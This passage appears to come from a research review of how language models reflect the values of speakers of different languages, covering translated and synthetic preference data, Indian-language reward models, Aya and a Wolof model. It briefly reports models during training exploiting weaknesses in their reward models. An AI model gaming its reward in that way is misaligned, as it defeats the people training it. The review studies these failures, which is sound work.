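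The extra training did not reliably add knowledge of India either. On 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs, Gajendra scored 45%, compared with 57% for the Llama 2 model it was built from. Sarvam-M fell from 81% to 79%, and only Aryabhatta improved, from 50% to 53%. Comparing each Indian model with the one it was built from gives better evidence than a correlation, but it tests only one way of adding text, which is to train a model further after it has already learned mostly from other sources. Agarwal and colleagues blame the shortage of text rooted in Indian life, especially in the first stage of training.

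One older result suggests that training text can matter at that stage. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked models in 11 languages to list ten items of a given kind, such as public holidays, songs or books, and counted how many belonged to a culture of that language. ERNIE, which was trained on both Chinese and English text, averaged 7.6 out of 10 in Chinese, while GPT-4 averaged 1.8. However, the two models differ in much besides their training text, and far more text is available in Chinese than in Hausa.

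### From survey answers to conversation

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick one of four options, so its survey answers may be a poor guide to what it tells them in conversation. When Durmus and colleagues let their model write freely about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that, as an AI, it had no personal beliefs, but the score records only the choice.

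The way a model's answers are collected can affect how closely they match speakers' answers more than the language does. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. He asked for either a number alone or reasons first, and used either the model's most likely output or a random sample of possible answers. When a Mistral model gave reasons first, its average squared difference from American respondents was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with the most likely output. The first figure is about the difference between two Western countries, and the second is more than twice the largest difference between any two countries he compared (0.069, for Germany and Iran).

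Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions were related in the same way as people's. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral set-up that best matched the American averages reproduced such links poorly. Its distance from the human pattern was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between countries. A model can therefore match a population's average answers without reproducing how people's answers are related. Libovický recommends letting models give reasons and sampling dozens of answers, which is harder in a language that a model writes badly.

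Wright and colleagues found that multiple-choice results do not always agree with what models write freely, but open-ended tests have given broadly similar results to the surveys. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) reports that GPT-3 changed the values in texts it rewrote, at times towards those dominant in the United States. In the lists that Wang and colleagues collected, ChatGPT averaged 7.3 out of 10 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. It offered Thanksgiving as a holiday to people writing in Chinese and Arabic.

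Zhang and colleagues found that some models' free-text responses became more traditional, and more concerned with economic and physical security, in Hindi but not in English, French, Italian or Portuguese. This may bring the responses closer to what some Indians prefer, although people's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, including India.

Some developers treat such differences between languages as a fault. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) presents a training method that makes a model's answers more consistent across eight languages. The relative gain was similar for multiple-choice questions and for short answers without options, so multiple-choice results can carry over to short answers, though these were only a phrase long. A model can also give the same answer in all eight languages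 without matching the speakers of any of them.

The study by Agarwal and colleagues came closest to ordinary use. They asked 115 Indians to write short texts about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or presented Indian life as exotic, and telling Sarvam-M to write as an Indian did not fix this. The groups had only 24 to 36 people each, all from Prolific, but the result agrees with the survey scores. The harm is also easier to see here, because the suggestions changed what people wrote about their own festivals and food.

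## Translated, synthetic and transferred preferences in place of native ones

Asking a model questions in speakers' own language brings its answers only a little closer to theirs, and sometimes no closer. Developers who want the model to reflect these speakers' preferences therefore need a record of them, which doesn't exist for most low-resource languages. Instead, developers translate prompts and answers from English, hope that preferences collected in larger languages will carry over, or have language models write comparisons based on survey answers. No rater who speaks the language made the choices in the resulting data, though it looks like ordinary preference data.

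### Translating prompts and answers

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, used translation to train Aya 23 8B, an open model for 23 languages that had not yet had any preference training. Most of them worked at the AI company Cohere, and they relied on its models to build the data:

1. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, and had translation software put them into the other 22 languages.
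2. Cohere's model Command, which works mainly in English, answered each prompt in English. Software translated these answers too.
3. Another Cohere model, Command R+, which the company had trained for use in many languages, answered each prompt directly in the language concerned.
4. Cohere's reward model scored the two answers, and the one with the higher score became the preferred response.

ShareGPT's users chose the conversation topics, and the reward model's scores determined which answer was labeled better, with no input from Turkish or Vietnamese speakers. Any human preference in the labels comes from the people whose judgments were used to train the reward model.

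Dang and colleagues mixed translated and direct answers deliberately. An earlier project, Okapi, had translated its prompts from English and then translated the answers back so that ChatGPT could rank them. Its models did worse than some that had no preference training. Dang and colleagues suspected that stiff, translated-sounding text was to blame, so they gave the model examples of it to avoid. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower in 91% of cases, so marking every translated answer as worse, without reading it, would have produced nearly the same labels. Turkish speakers would presumably welcome a model that sounds less translated, but such labels contain almost no information about how they want it to discuss marriage or religion.

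Dang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained models with the original on 200 test prompts in each language. The best version won 54.4% of the comparisons, lost 35.8% and tied the rest. Preference training raised the win rate against Meta's Llama 3 8B from 66.6% to 72.4%.

That best version had preference data in only five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese). In the 18 languages without preference data, it still won 54.9% of comparisons and lost 35.5%. Training on English preferences alone helped less, with 46.4% wins and 38.9% losses across all 23 languages. These results come from reinforcement learning. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, never won more than 50.2%.

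This is good evidence that general answer quality carries over between languages, at least between large ones (the 23 cover about half of the world's population). It is weak evidence about values, because the test set was designed to avoid instructions with cultural or geographic references. Translating ShareGPT's prompts does not change their topics, and Dang and colleagues warn that these prompts come disproportionately from Western countries and the Global North, which could skew the model towards a narrow range of viewpoints.

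### When speakers prefer the machine's version

*Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages* (El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat, 2026) tests whether native speakers prefer machine translations that a person has corrected. The text comes from Wikipedia, whose translation tool gives volunteer editors a machine translation of an English article to correct. The researchers collected 4,335 passages in both the machine's version and the editor's. Through Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, they recruited three native speakers of each language and asked them to pick the better version without telling them which was which.

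| Language | Share preferring the machine translation | Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 86% | 0.70 |
| Igbo | 62% | 0.72 |
| Swahili | A majority | 0.37 |
| Yorùbá | 27% | 0.57 |
| Hausa | About 4% | 0.83 |

Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The Zulu annotators therefore largely agreed with one another, as did the Hausa annotators, but the two languages gave opposite results. The Swahili annotators often disagreed with one another.

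Annotators mostly chose the version that read more naturally. They also often complained, especially in Igbo, Swahili and Zulu, that the editor had left out part of the English text. Some editors may have meant to summarise or adapt the article for local readers, and an annotator comparing it with the English would mark any cuts as omissions.

A developer could turn such edits into preference data automatically by always marking the human version as better. Most of the Zulu labels would be wrong and nearly all of the Hausa ones right, but nobody could tell which labels were wrong without asking speakers.

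None of this shows that people prefer machine translation to good native writing. Wikipedia's editors started from the machine's text, often work in a hurry, and vary in how well they know both languages. The researchers kept only pairs in which both versions passed an automatic quality check and differed by between 5 and 40 characters, which excluded the worst translations and the complete rewrites. El Oirghi and colleagues did not compare either version with an article written in Zulu from the start. The study does show that we can't assume a text is good because a human worked on it.

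### English preferences in a Wolof model

Wolof has about 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal, and very little digital text. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the telecommunications company Orange adapted Alibaba's Qwen3 models to the language, mainly for customer service. The models have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

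Orange's team translated most of the Wolof instruction data with Google Translate. Two native speakers rated 50 translated sentences, and the average scores were 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof, which is encouraging for a small sample. The translated material includes examples from Anthropic's early helpfulness data, so the model learned to be helpful in Wolof partly from conversations that people had with a model in English.

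For the preference stage, the team used DPO with Dolci, a collection of 233,804 preference pairs from the open model OLMo 3, without translating any of it. About 98% of the collection is in English and none is in Wolof. The pairs cover instruction following, general knowledge, coding, mathematics and safety. The team wanted to strengthen the model's general behaviour as an assistant after it had learned Wolof, without new Wolof data.

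In these models, the language and the preferences therefore come from different sources. The instruction stage produced most of the improvement in Wolof, and the effect of DPO varied with model size. Lecorvé and colleagues suggest that settings tuned for the 8-billion-parameter version may not have suited the other sizes. Even where DPO helped, it could only pass on preferences already in Dolci.

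Wolof speakers compared answers only after Orange's 8-billion-parameter model had been trained. Twelve speakers, all Orange employees, judged pairs of answers from five models without knowing which model had written each answer. They worked through 100 samples from each of nine tasks. Orange's model had a 57% chance of winning on overall preference, compared with 67% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for the original Qwen3.

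Many of those choices were native judgments of Wolof text, which Dolci lacks. The team used the choices to test the models rather than to train them, so no Wolof speaker's preference entered the preference stage. This was a sensible use of scarce data, because the team would otherwise have had only automatic scores. The safety tests were also in English, and Lecorvé and colleagues say the models still need to be tested in Wolof for risks such as phishing and culturally inappropriate answers.

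### Why a reward model can fail in another language

Preferences carried over well in Dang and colleagues' experiment, so it may seem that English data is enough. Whether it is depends on how well the underlying language model can read the language. A typical reward model consists of a language model with a small scoring layer on top, and its score is roughly

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

where $h(x, y)$ is the list of numbers with which the language model represents prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $w$ is a list of weights that training adjusts to fit people's comparisons. If $y_s$ is a safe response and $y_u$ an unsafe one, the gap between their scores is

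$$w \cdot \big(h(x, y_s) - h(x, y_u)\big)$$

Training on English comparisons makes this gap positive for English text. It stays positive in Hindi if the language model represents a Hindi refusal much as it represents an English one. In a language the model was barely trained on, its representations of the two responses being compared may differ mainly in length or in a few familiar words. Whether the gap is positive or negative can then depend largely on chance, however good the English comparisons were.

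*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) translated an English request for help hotwiring a car, along with one safe and one unsafe response, into Hindi and Bodo, a language of north-east India. An open reward model scored the safe response higher in English and Hindi. In Bodo it scored the unsafe response higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores predict that a person would prefer the unsafe response 77% of the time.

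Beyond this single example, the scores of safe and unsafe responses generally overlapped heavily in Bodo but were clearly separate in English. Ghosal and colleagues also translated three well-known English preference datasets into four less-resourced Indian languages and checked the translations by hand. They counted how often a reward model scored the preferred response higher. Two reward models were often close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one of them was right only 44% of the time on safety data in Santali.

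Their remedy, Relic, leaves the reward model unchanged and shows it solved examples before it scores a response. Each example contains a good response and a bad one from a related language with more data, such as Hindi or Bengali. A search model picks the examples. To train it, the researchers took Bodo responses already labelled good or bad, tried different pairs of examples on the reward model, and taught the search model to find pairs that moved the score in the right direction. Relic needs some labelled Bodo responses, but not two competing answers to the same prompt, which are harder to collect.

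The table shows the accuracy of the larger reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, without examples and with Relic.

| Language | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | WebGPT (answers to questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% → 64.3% | 50.3% → 62.9% | 51.7% → 57.9% |
| Santali | 43.8% → 67.9% | 61.0% → 66.3% | 45.9% → 60.3% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% → 62.8% | 59.3% → 68.3% | 48.9% → 62.5% |
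| Odia | 62.5% → 77.7% | 50.1% → 67.4% | 53.2% → 65.9% |

The 12.81-point gain that Ghosal and colleagues highlight for Bodo comes from a smaller reward model, whose accuracy on WebGPT rose from 54.61% to 67.42%. Across both models and all three datasets, Bodo gained between 6 and 15 points. Despite this improvement, the models still misrank about a third of the pairs or more.

Wrong scores can do more damage in reinforcement learning than their number suggests, because training pushes the language model toward responses that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. When Dang and colleagues increased their data to 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, the model began to deteriorate after half a pass through the data, and they suspect that it was exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Ghosal and colleagues did not train a language model with Relic's scores, so it isn't known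 how much the extra accuracy would help.

In these tests, the correct answer for each Bodo pair is the response somebody chose in the English original. If a Bodo speaker would have chosen the other response, a reward model that scored that response higher would be marked wrong. This hardly matters for requests about hotwiring cars, but it could matter a good deal for HH-RLHF, where the annotators judged whether an answer was helpful to them.

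### Writing preferences from survey answers

Preference data can start from surveys of people in the country concerned. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The team has published data for 20 of the countries, with 100 respondents from each, and says the same procedure would work for the rest. Three of its members had earlier tested India's regional models and found American values in them.

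The 2,000 respondents were chosen so that each country's sample matched the survey's mix of sexes, age groups and education levels. The survey's questions were sorted into 59 groups, and only the 41 groups that ask what people ought to do or value were kept. Questions about what the world is like, such as whether elections are fair, were dropped because a person's view on that doesn't settle what a chatbot should advise. Questions about personal habits, such as attending religious services, were also dropped.

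For each respondent and group of questions, the researchers then gave a language model the respondent's demographic profile, the questions and their answers. The model wrote five triplets, each with a user's request for advice, a response in line with the respondent's answers and a plausible response that went against them. A model then expanded the responses into the sort of text an assistant would write. The researchers picked at random among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. All of the text is in English.

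The dataset has roughly 500,000 triplets, or about 250 per respondent. (Five triplets for each of 41 groups would make only 205, and the main description doesn't explain the difference.) It is larger than the preference datasets from human raters described earlier, but all of its human information comes from 2,000 sets of survey answers. Writing another 250 triplets about the same person would add more varied scenarios without adding information about her opinions.

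Suppose a woman in Zimbabwe told a survey interviewer that family was very important to her and work less so. A language model might turn this into a story about a job offer in another city and mark the advice to stay at home as preferred. But she might have taken the job because her family needed the money. She gave only the survey answer, and the model generated both the dilemma and the judgement of how her answer applied to it.

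### What the synthetic data preserves

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether differences between countries remained after the rewriting. For 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, a simple classifier identified the country 89.4% of the time from the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the accuracy on the generated responses could come from local details that the language models added rather than from the respondents' values. The researchers reduced that risk by comparing each preferred response with its rejected counterpart, which should cancel out much of what the two have in common.

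People within each country also differ from one another in PLURAL about as much as they did in the survey, so at least in the data, India is not reduced to one typical Indian.

To find out whether a model could learn from it, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO for each of the five countries. They tested these versions against GLOBE, an older study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. It scores societies on nine dimensions, such as how far people accept unequal power or plan for the future. The models responded to 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses from 1 to 7. The measure of error was

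$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \left| m_d - g_d \right|$$

where $m_d$ is the model's average score on dimension $d$ and $g_d$ is the country's.

The error was between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India) lower than with the original Llama. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4–6.3%. The survey answers themselves seem to matter, since in a separate test for India, triplets based on survey respondents cut the error by 18.1%, while the same number based on invented personas cut it by 7.0%. One weakness is that GPT-5 Mini both wrote part of the training data and scored the results. Dang and colleagues had avoided this overlap by using one model to label their data and another to judge the outcome.

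The researchers also recruited 176 human evaluators on Prolific from India, Brazil and Japan. They left out Malaysia and Zimbabwe because the site had too few participants there. Each evaluator read ten dilemmas, each with two responses, and chose the response more typical of values commonly held in their country. The PLURAL model's response had a 72% chance of being chosen over the original Llama's in India and a 71% chance in Japan. In Brazil the chance was 58%, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

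A second comparison set the PLURAL model against one trained on Community Alignment, which contains choices by human annotators. The PLURAL model won in India, with 62%, and roughly tied in Brazil, with 52%. These results don't show that synthetic judgments represent people better than their own do, because the evaluators were asked about national values, which PLURAL was built to convey, whereas Community Alignment records which answers people liked. The answer a particular Indian wants can be quite different from a typical Indian answer. The evaluators were also mostly young and male, and they saw the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most.

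After training, the five models were similar and kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, so part of the improvement may be a shift that all five share. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses, without DPO, kept 30%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the data contains more variation between countries than current training methods pass on.

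### What it leaves out

PLURAL is entirely in English because the researchers wanted to study values separately from language. Anyone who wants a model to answer in Shona would have to translate the triplets or rely on transfer from English, and the scores might then be no more reliable than those in Bodo.

The respondents' own words are also missing. Interviewers recorded only which option people chose, and language models generated the reasons. People who give the same answer about divorce may do so on religious grounds or because of what happened to a sister, but the survey doesn't record why. The models supply reasons they have learned to associate with, for example, an elderly man in Japan or a young woman in Brazil. Agarwal and colleagues checked some of the text by hand and found it well grounded in the survey, though with occasional irrelevant cultural details.

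Groups within a country are in the data but have little influence on the trained models, because the experiments aim at national averages. The sampling also ignores language. If the researchers drew 100 Nigerians in proportion to the World Values Survey's sample, they could expect about 34 who speak Hausa at home, five who speak Pidgin and one or two who speak Tiv. The margin of error for the 34 Hausa speakers would be about 17 points, before allowing for clustering. Running the procedure on every Nigerian respondent would help Hausa speakers far more than Tiv speakers.

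Some of the views the data preserves are undesirable. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains advice to that effect. Training on PLURAL hardly changed the models' scores on gender equality, which Agarwal and colleagues think may be due to Llama's existing safety training. They leave it to others to decide whether the respondents' views or the safety training should take priority.

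### Starting from a few hundred real judgments

A developer who can reach some speakers, but not thousands, can use their preferences to label a larger dataset. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) collect up to 500 comparisons from the group they want to represent and use them to train a probe, which is a weighted sum of a language model's internal numbers, much like $w \cdot h$ above. They then use the probe to label 50,000 more pairs, which nobody in the group has seen, for ordinary preference training.

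They argue against simply asking an existing model to guess what the group would prefer. In PRISM's data, the responses participants chose and those they rejected had different internal representations in a model that had only been pretrained on text. After the usual alignment training, the difference shrank or vanished. This suggests that aligning a model to one set of preferences can make it worse at recognising others. PRISM's participants all spoke English, though, so the evidence concerns places and age groups, not languages.

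The method did better than training on the same 500 judgments alone. Its labels are rough. On HH-RLHF the probe agreed with the human annotators 57–62% of the time, though the annotators agreed with each other only about 63% of the time. A small project could collect 500 comparisons in a language like Hausa, and a speaker's choices would at least determine which way the other 50,000 labels lean.

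"Low-resource" in the title means that labels are scarce. Galatolo and Beloucif ran their main training experiments on standard datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and have not shown that the method works for preferences in an African language. Like a reward model, the probe also depends on how well the model represents the text. In a separate test, probes classified the sentiment of African-language texts correctly more than 70% of the time in most languages, but only 58–60% in Amharic.

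## What Aya collected and how it was used

Developers turn to translated and synthetic data because they have so little data from speakers themselves. In 2023 Cohere For AI, a nonprofit research lab run by the company Cohere, set out to collect some through its Aya project (the name is Twi for "fern"), which invited fluent speakers of any language to write examples for training language models. The resulting dataset has 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest multilingual instruction dataset written or edited by people, and reports 2,997 contributors from 119 countries.

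### How volunteers joined and what they did

The project began with the 101 languages that mT5, an older multilingual model from Google, can process. Some attracted too few volunteers to reach the minimum of 50 contributions. Wolof was not on the list, but the organisers added it because enough Wolof speakers joined.

Six volunteer regional leads chose 84 Language Ambassadors, who had to be native speakers. Ambassadors recruited other speakers, ran sessions where people wrote examples together, and reported problems with the data in their language. Newcomers could attend a weekly online introduction, which ended with everyone submitting a few examples.

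Contributors needed to read and write a language comfortably, but they did not need a degree or any experience with AI. They received no pay. The organisers posted gifts to committed volunteers but found no carrier for Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

The project's website offered three tasks:

1. Writing. A contributor made up a prompt and answered it, preferably drawing on her own language, culture, literature, history or region.
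2. Editing. She corrected or expanded an existing pair. To provide material, the organisers had translated samples from 19 public datasets with NLLB, a translation model from Meta, which gave about a million pairs.
3. Rating. She gave other people's work a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A leaderboard showed each contributor's average rating.

The guidelines called for correct grammar and spelling, a clear instruction, and a correct answer in full sentences, not written by a language model. They also encouraged editors to add detail, and edited answers were on average 25% longer than the originals. Longer instruction-answer pairs tended to get better ratings, but the correlation was weak (0.27).

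| How the pair came about | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 138,844 |
| Edited from another contributor's pair | 43,641 |
| Edited from a template-based pair | 11,013 |
| Edited from a machine translation | 7,757 |
| Edited from xP3, an older instruction dataset | 2,859 |

The dataset keeps every pair that people wrote from scratch, and edited versions if the edit changed at least five characters. The 43,641 edits of contributors' own pairs are therefore new versions of examples already in the dataset. Without them, it has about 160,000 separate examples.

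### A few people per language

The figure of 2,997 contributors counts everyone who registered on the website. The paper's data card lists 2,007 people from 110 countries, and the download page, Cohere For AI's *Aya Dataset*, has demographic records for 1,456 annotators. Singh and colleagues also report an average of 24.75 annotators per language, which comes to about 1,600 across 65 languages, counting anyone who worked in two languages twice. Roughly half of those who registered therefore probably wrote or edited the published data.

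Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has the most pairs (14,597), and Kurdish has the fewest (79). The project classifies 31 of the 65 languages as low-resource, including Malagasy, so having little text online did not prevent Malagasy speakers from contributing a lot. As with Danish on the French voting site, the number of speakers does not explain the ranking.

The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, the five most active people supplied every pair, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did all the writing and editing. Malagasy, Tamil, Nepali, Hindi, English and Portuguese were among the languages where the work was most evenly spread.

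Even 15 annotators can amount to far fewer if one of them does most of the work. A common way to measure this is the effective number of contributors,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of a language's pairs that person $i$ supplied. If 15 people contribute equally, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 15. If one of them writes half the pairs and the other 14 divide the rest equally, it drops to 3.7. For Zulu and Sindhi it is 1.

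Singh and colleagues warn that a language's data may therefore represent the opinions of one contributor or a narrow range of cultural viewpoints. French annotations, for example, might cover the food and songs of France in detail but include little about those of Togo or Senegal. Of the people who registered, 79% were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. Like PRISM, Aya could not include people who could not read and write.

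Unlike the French site, Aya collected demographic information about its annotators. Each published pair carries an anonymous code for its annotator, and a separate file gives that person's age range, gender, country, languages and dialects. A developer could use this information to limit the influence of any one prolific volunteer, or to check whether Hausa pairs came from Niger as well as Nigeria.

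### The case for participation

Singh and colleagues present Aya as a model for participatory research, in which the people a technology affects help to make it. They argue mainly that fluency in a language is a different skill from expertise in machine learning, and that ordinary research projects recruit only for machine learning expertise. Opening the website to anyone brought in knowledge that a laboratory would not have had. The Telugu ambassador knew that chatbots did badly with Sathakam, a traditional form of poetry taught in schools, and volunteers added as many of these poems as they could find. Some contributors wrote examples with their grandparents. Others challenged the organisers' decisions about what counted as a language and what as a dialect.

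Volunteers also had plans of their own for the data. The Malagasy ambassador intended to use it at hackathons to build voice-to-text apps for people who cannot read. (Who controls data that a community has made is a question for the next section.)

Some evidence suggests that the pairs were good. Annotators approved of 81% of the original contributions they rated, compared with 50% for xP3. But the raters were volunteers in the same project, and many older datasets contain one-word answers, which the guidelines told raters to mark down. So these ratings are better evidence that contributors followed the guidelines than that other speakers would like the answers.

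Relying on volunteers also made the dataset vulnerable to outside events. The Burmese team began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew when civil war in Myanmar interrupted their work. The Armenian ambassador left because of a conflict, and Armenian is not among the dataset's 65 languages. Power cuts and poor connections shortened meetings elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues list further limits. The project covered 65 languages, less than 1% of those in use, and could not serve languages without a written tradition. It kept languages separate, although many speakers mix two in one sentence, and it has no examples from some widely spoken regional dialects of Malay. The website had no button for reporting offensive text, though reviewers did not report any.

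### Half a billion pairs from templates and translation

The project also released the much larger Aya Collection, with 513,579,625 pairs in 114 languages. Volunteers wrote a tiny part of it by hand. The rest comes from 44 datasets that volunteers converted with templates and 19 that NLLB translated from English.

A template turns labelled data into instructions. For a tweet labelled positive, it produces a prompt asking for the tweet's sentiment and an answer saying it is positive. A fluent speaker writes the template once, and software fills it in thousands of times. Machine translation requires even less work from speakers, but its quality varied widely. Singh and colleagues compared NLLB's output with reference translations, using a 0-to-100 score based on how many short character sequences the two shared. The average was 48, and scores ranged from 11 to 70. The team left out two language-script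 combinations after finding serious errors.

The effect on a low-resource language can be worked out for Malagasy. Its share of the human-written set is

$$\frac{14{,}597}{204{,}114} \approx 7.2\%$$

Singh and colleagues chart the size of each language in the Collection but do not print the numbers, so its share there has to be estimated. An equal split between 114 languages would give each about 4.5 million pairs:

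$$\frac{1}{114} \approx 0.9\%$$

Malagasy is somewhat below the middle of the chart, so its true share is probably lower than estimated. By this estimate, its share falls by a factor of eight, and there are about 300 Malagasy pairs from templates and translation for every one that a speaker wrote or edited. The 14,597 pairs that speakers wrote or edited make up about 0.003% of the Collection.

Kurdish, by contrast, has only 0.04% of the human-written pairs but appears to be about the eighth-largest language in the Collection, probably because NLLB translates into two varieties of it. Nearly all of its text in the Collection must therefore be translated from English, so someone who looked only at the Collection would wrongly think Kurdish was well supplied.

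Singh and colleagues wanted languages with few Wikipedia articles to have a reasonable amount of training data, so they added translations, which made the totals more even. But Kurdish and Malagasy speakers did not choose what the added pairs say.

### An example answer is not a preference

The Aya Dataset is instruction data. Its published fields are the prompt, the answer, the language, whether the pair is original or edited, and the annotator's code. It does not include answers that annotators rejected in favor of another.

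This affects what a model can learn. In instruction training, developers adjust the model to reduce

$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the contributor's answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. Training makes that answer more likely. It does not tell the model which other answers would have been nearly as good and which would have offended the contributor. The rejected answers in DPO's pairs supply some of that information.

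If a Hausa speaker writes a prompt asking whether a young couple should live with the husband's parents, and answers that they should, the pair records one answer she thought good. The dataset doesn't show whether she would have been just as happy with an answer that set out both sides or would have strongly disliked it.

Aya's ratings don't show the raters' opinions on the topics they read about. A thumbs up meant that a prompt and its answer met the guidelines on grammar, clarity, correctness and completeness, so two people with opposite views on where couples should live could both approve a well-written answer. Cohere For AI also doesn't list the ratings among the published dataset's fields.

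The edits come closer to a preference, because somebody thought the new version was better. Turning the 43,641 edits of contributors' pairs into comparisons would be awkward, since no field links an edited pair to its original and an edit may have changed the prompt as well. Many edits also just made the answer longer, so a model trained on them might learn mainly to prefer longer answers. Other speakers may prefer the version before the edit, as Zulu speakers' reactions to Wikipedia edits showed.

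### Aya 101

Cohere has since released several Aya models. The table covers three of them and has separate columns for preference training and tests of the finished model.

| Model | Languages | Preference stage | What chose between answers in that stage | What judged open-ended answers in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 (February 2024) | 101 | None | – | Professional annotators and a language model |
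| Aya Expanse (October 2024) | 23 | DPO in two stages | Cohere's internal reward model | GPT-4o |
| Tiny Aya Global (February 2026) | 70 | A short stage for identity and safety | Not specified | GPT-4.1 |

Aya 101 is the model most directly connected to the volunteers' work. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (*Aya Model*, 2024) trained it to follow instructions in 101 languages, more than half of them lower-resourced. They started from the largest version of mT5, which has 13 billion parameters. They trained it on the Aya Dataset, the Aya Collection, an extended version of xP3, other openly licensed datasets, and answers written by Cohere's Command model and machine-translated into 93 languages.

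Cohere For AI puts the whole mixture at 203 million examples, and *Aya Model* gives a training budget of 25 million samples. If the developers had drawn evenly from the mixture, about 25,000 of those samples, or one in a thousand, would have come from the Aya Dataset. They gave the sources different weights, so the actual share may have been much larger.

Professional annotators compared responses from Aya 101 and mT0x, but only after Aya 101 had been trained. mT0x also started from the 13-billion-parameter mT5 and covers the same number of languages. The annotators preferred Aya 101 77% of the time on average. Cohere For AI's overview gives no figures for individual languages, and the average could include languages in which Aya 101 did no better than mT0x. The result is good evidence that the newer mixture of data produced better answers overall. It cannot show how much of the improvement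 came from the volunteers, because the mixture also contained translated answers from Command.

Figures by language are available for a related human check, in which professional annotators corrected machine-translated test prompts in six languages. Cohere paid them 30 Canadian dollars an hour, and a second annotator reviewed each correction.

| Language | Prompts that annotators changed | Edits per 100 words of the corrected text |
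|---|---|---|
| Russian | 86.5% | 37.4 |
| French | 84.5% | 5.6 |
| Spanish | 75.5% | 9.1 |
| Serbian | 72.5% | 9.1 |
| Hindi | 60.0% | 6.2 |
| Arabic | 41.0% | 10.8 |

Annotators corrected the translated test prompts in six languages, all of which have plenty of text by the project's classification. They had instructions to keep changes small, but they still altered at least two in five prompts. One translated prompt offered a choice between a species of fish and "tired", presumably because "bleak" is also the name of a fish. The test set used NLLB's translations uncorrected in the other languages, so a low score in Igbo or Shona may be partly due to a prompt that made no sense.

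### Aya Expanse

Cohere designed its next models to perform better in fewer languages. Cohere For AI released Aya Expanse on 24 October 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cohere announces Aya Expanse multilingual AI model family for researchers* (2024). It covers the same 23 languages as Aya 23. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) describes these languages as high- and mid-resource. Comparing the lists shows that none of the 31 low-resource languages in the Aya Dataset is among them. Malagasy, the language to which volunteers had contributed most, is missing, as is every language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

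*Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cohere trained two models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The instruction data came from a pool of "teacher" models, each trained for a group of languages. Each teacher answered every prompt, an internal reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the training example. The description of this process does not mention the Aya Dataset.

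Preference training had two stages, both using DPO. The first used the teachers' highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen response and their lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. In the second, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the developers trained on the resulting pairs, then repeated the process with the improved model. They stopped after three rounds because further rounds helped little and sometimes led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. No speakers labelled the pairs, as in the 2024 experiment with translated answers. The recipe doesn't specify whose preferences were used to train the reward model, or in which languages.

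Preference training added 7.1 points to the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse model's win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B. The larger Aya Expanse model won 54% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice its size. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, which used 500 English prompts and their Google Translate versions in the other 22 languages. Dang and colleagues first tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini as a judge and found that it favoured Aya Expanse, so they reported GPT-4o's results instead. This was a careful choice, but Turkish speakers would be the natural people to ask when two automatic judges disagree about answers in Turkish.

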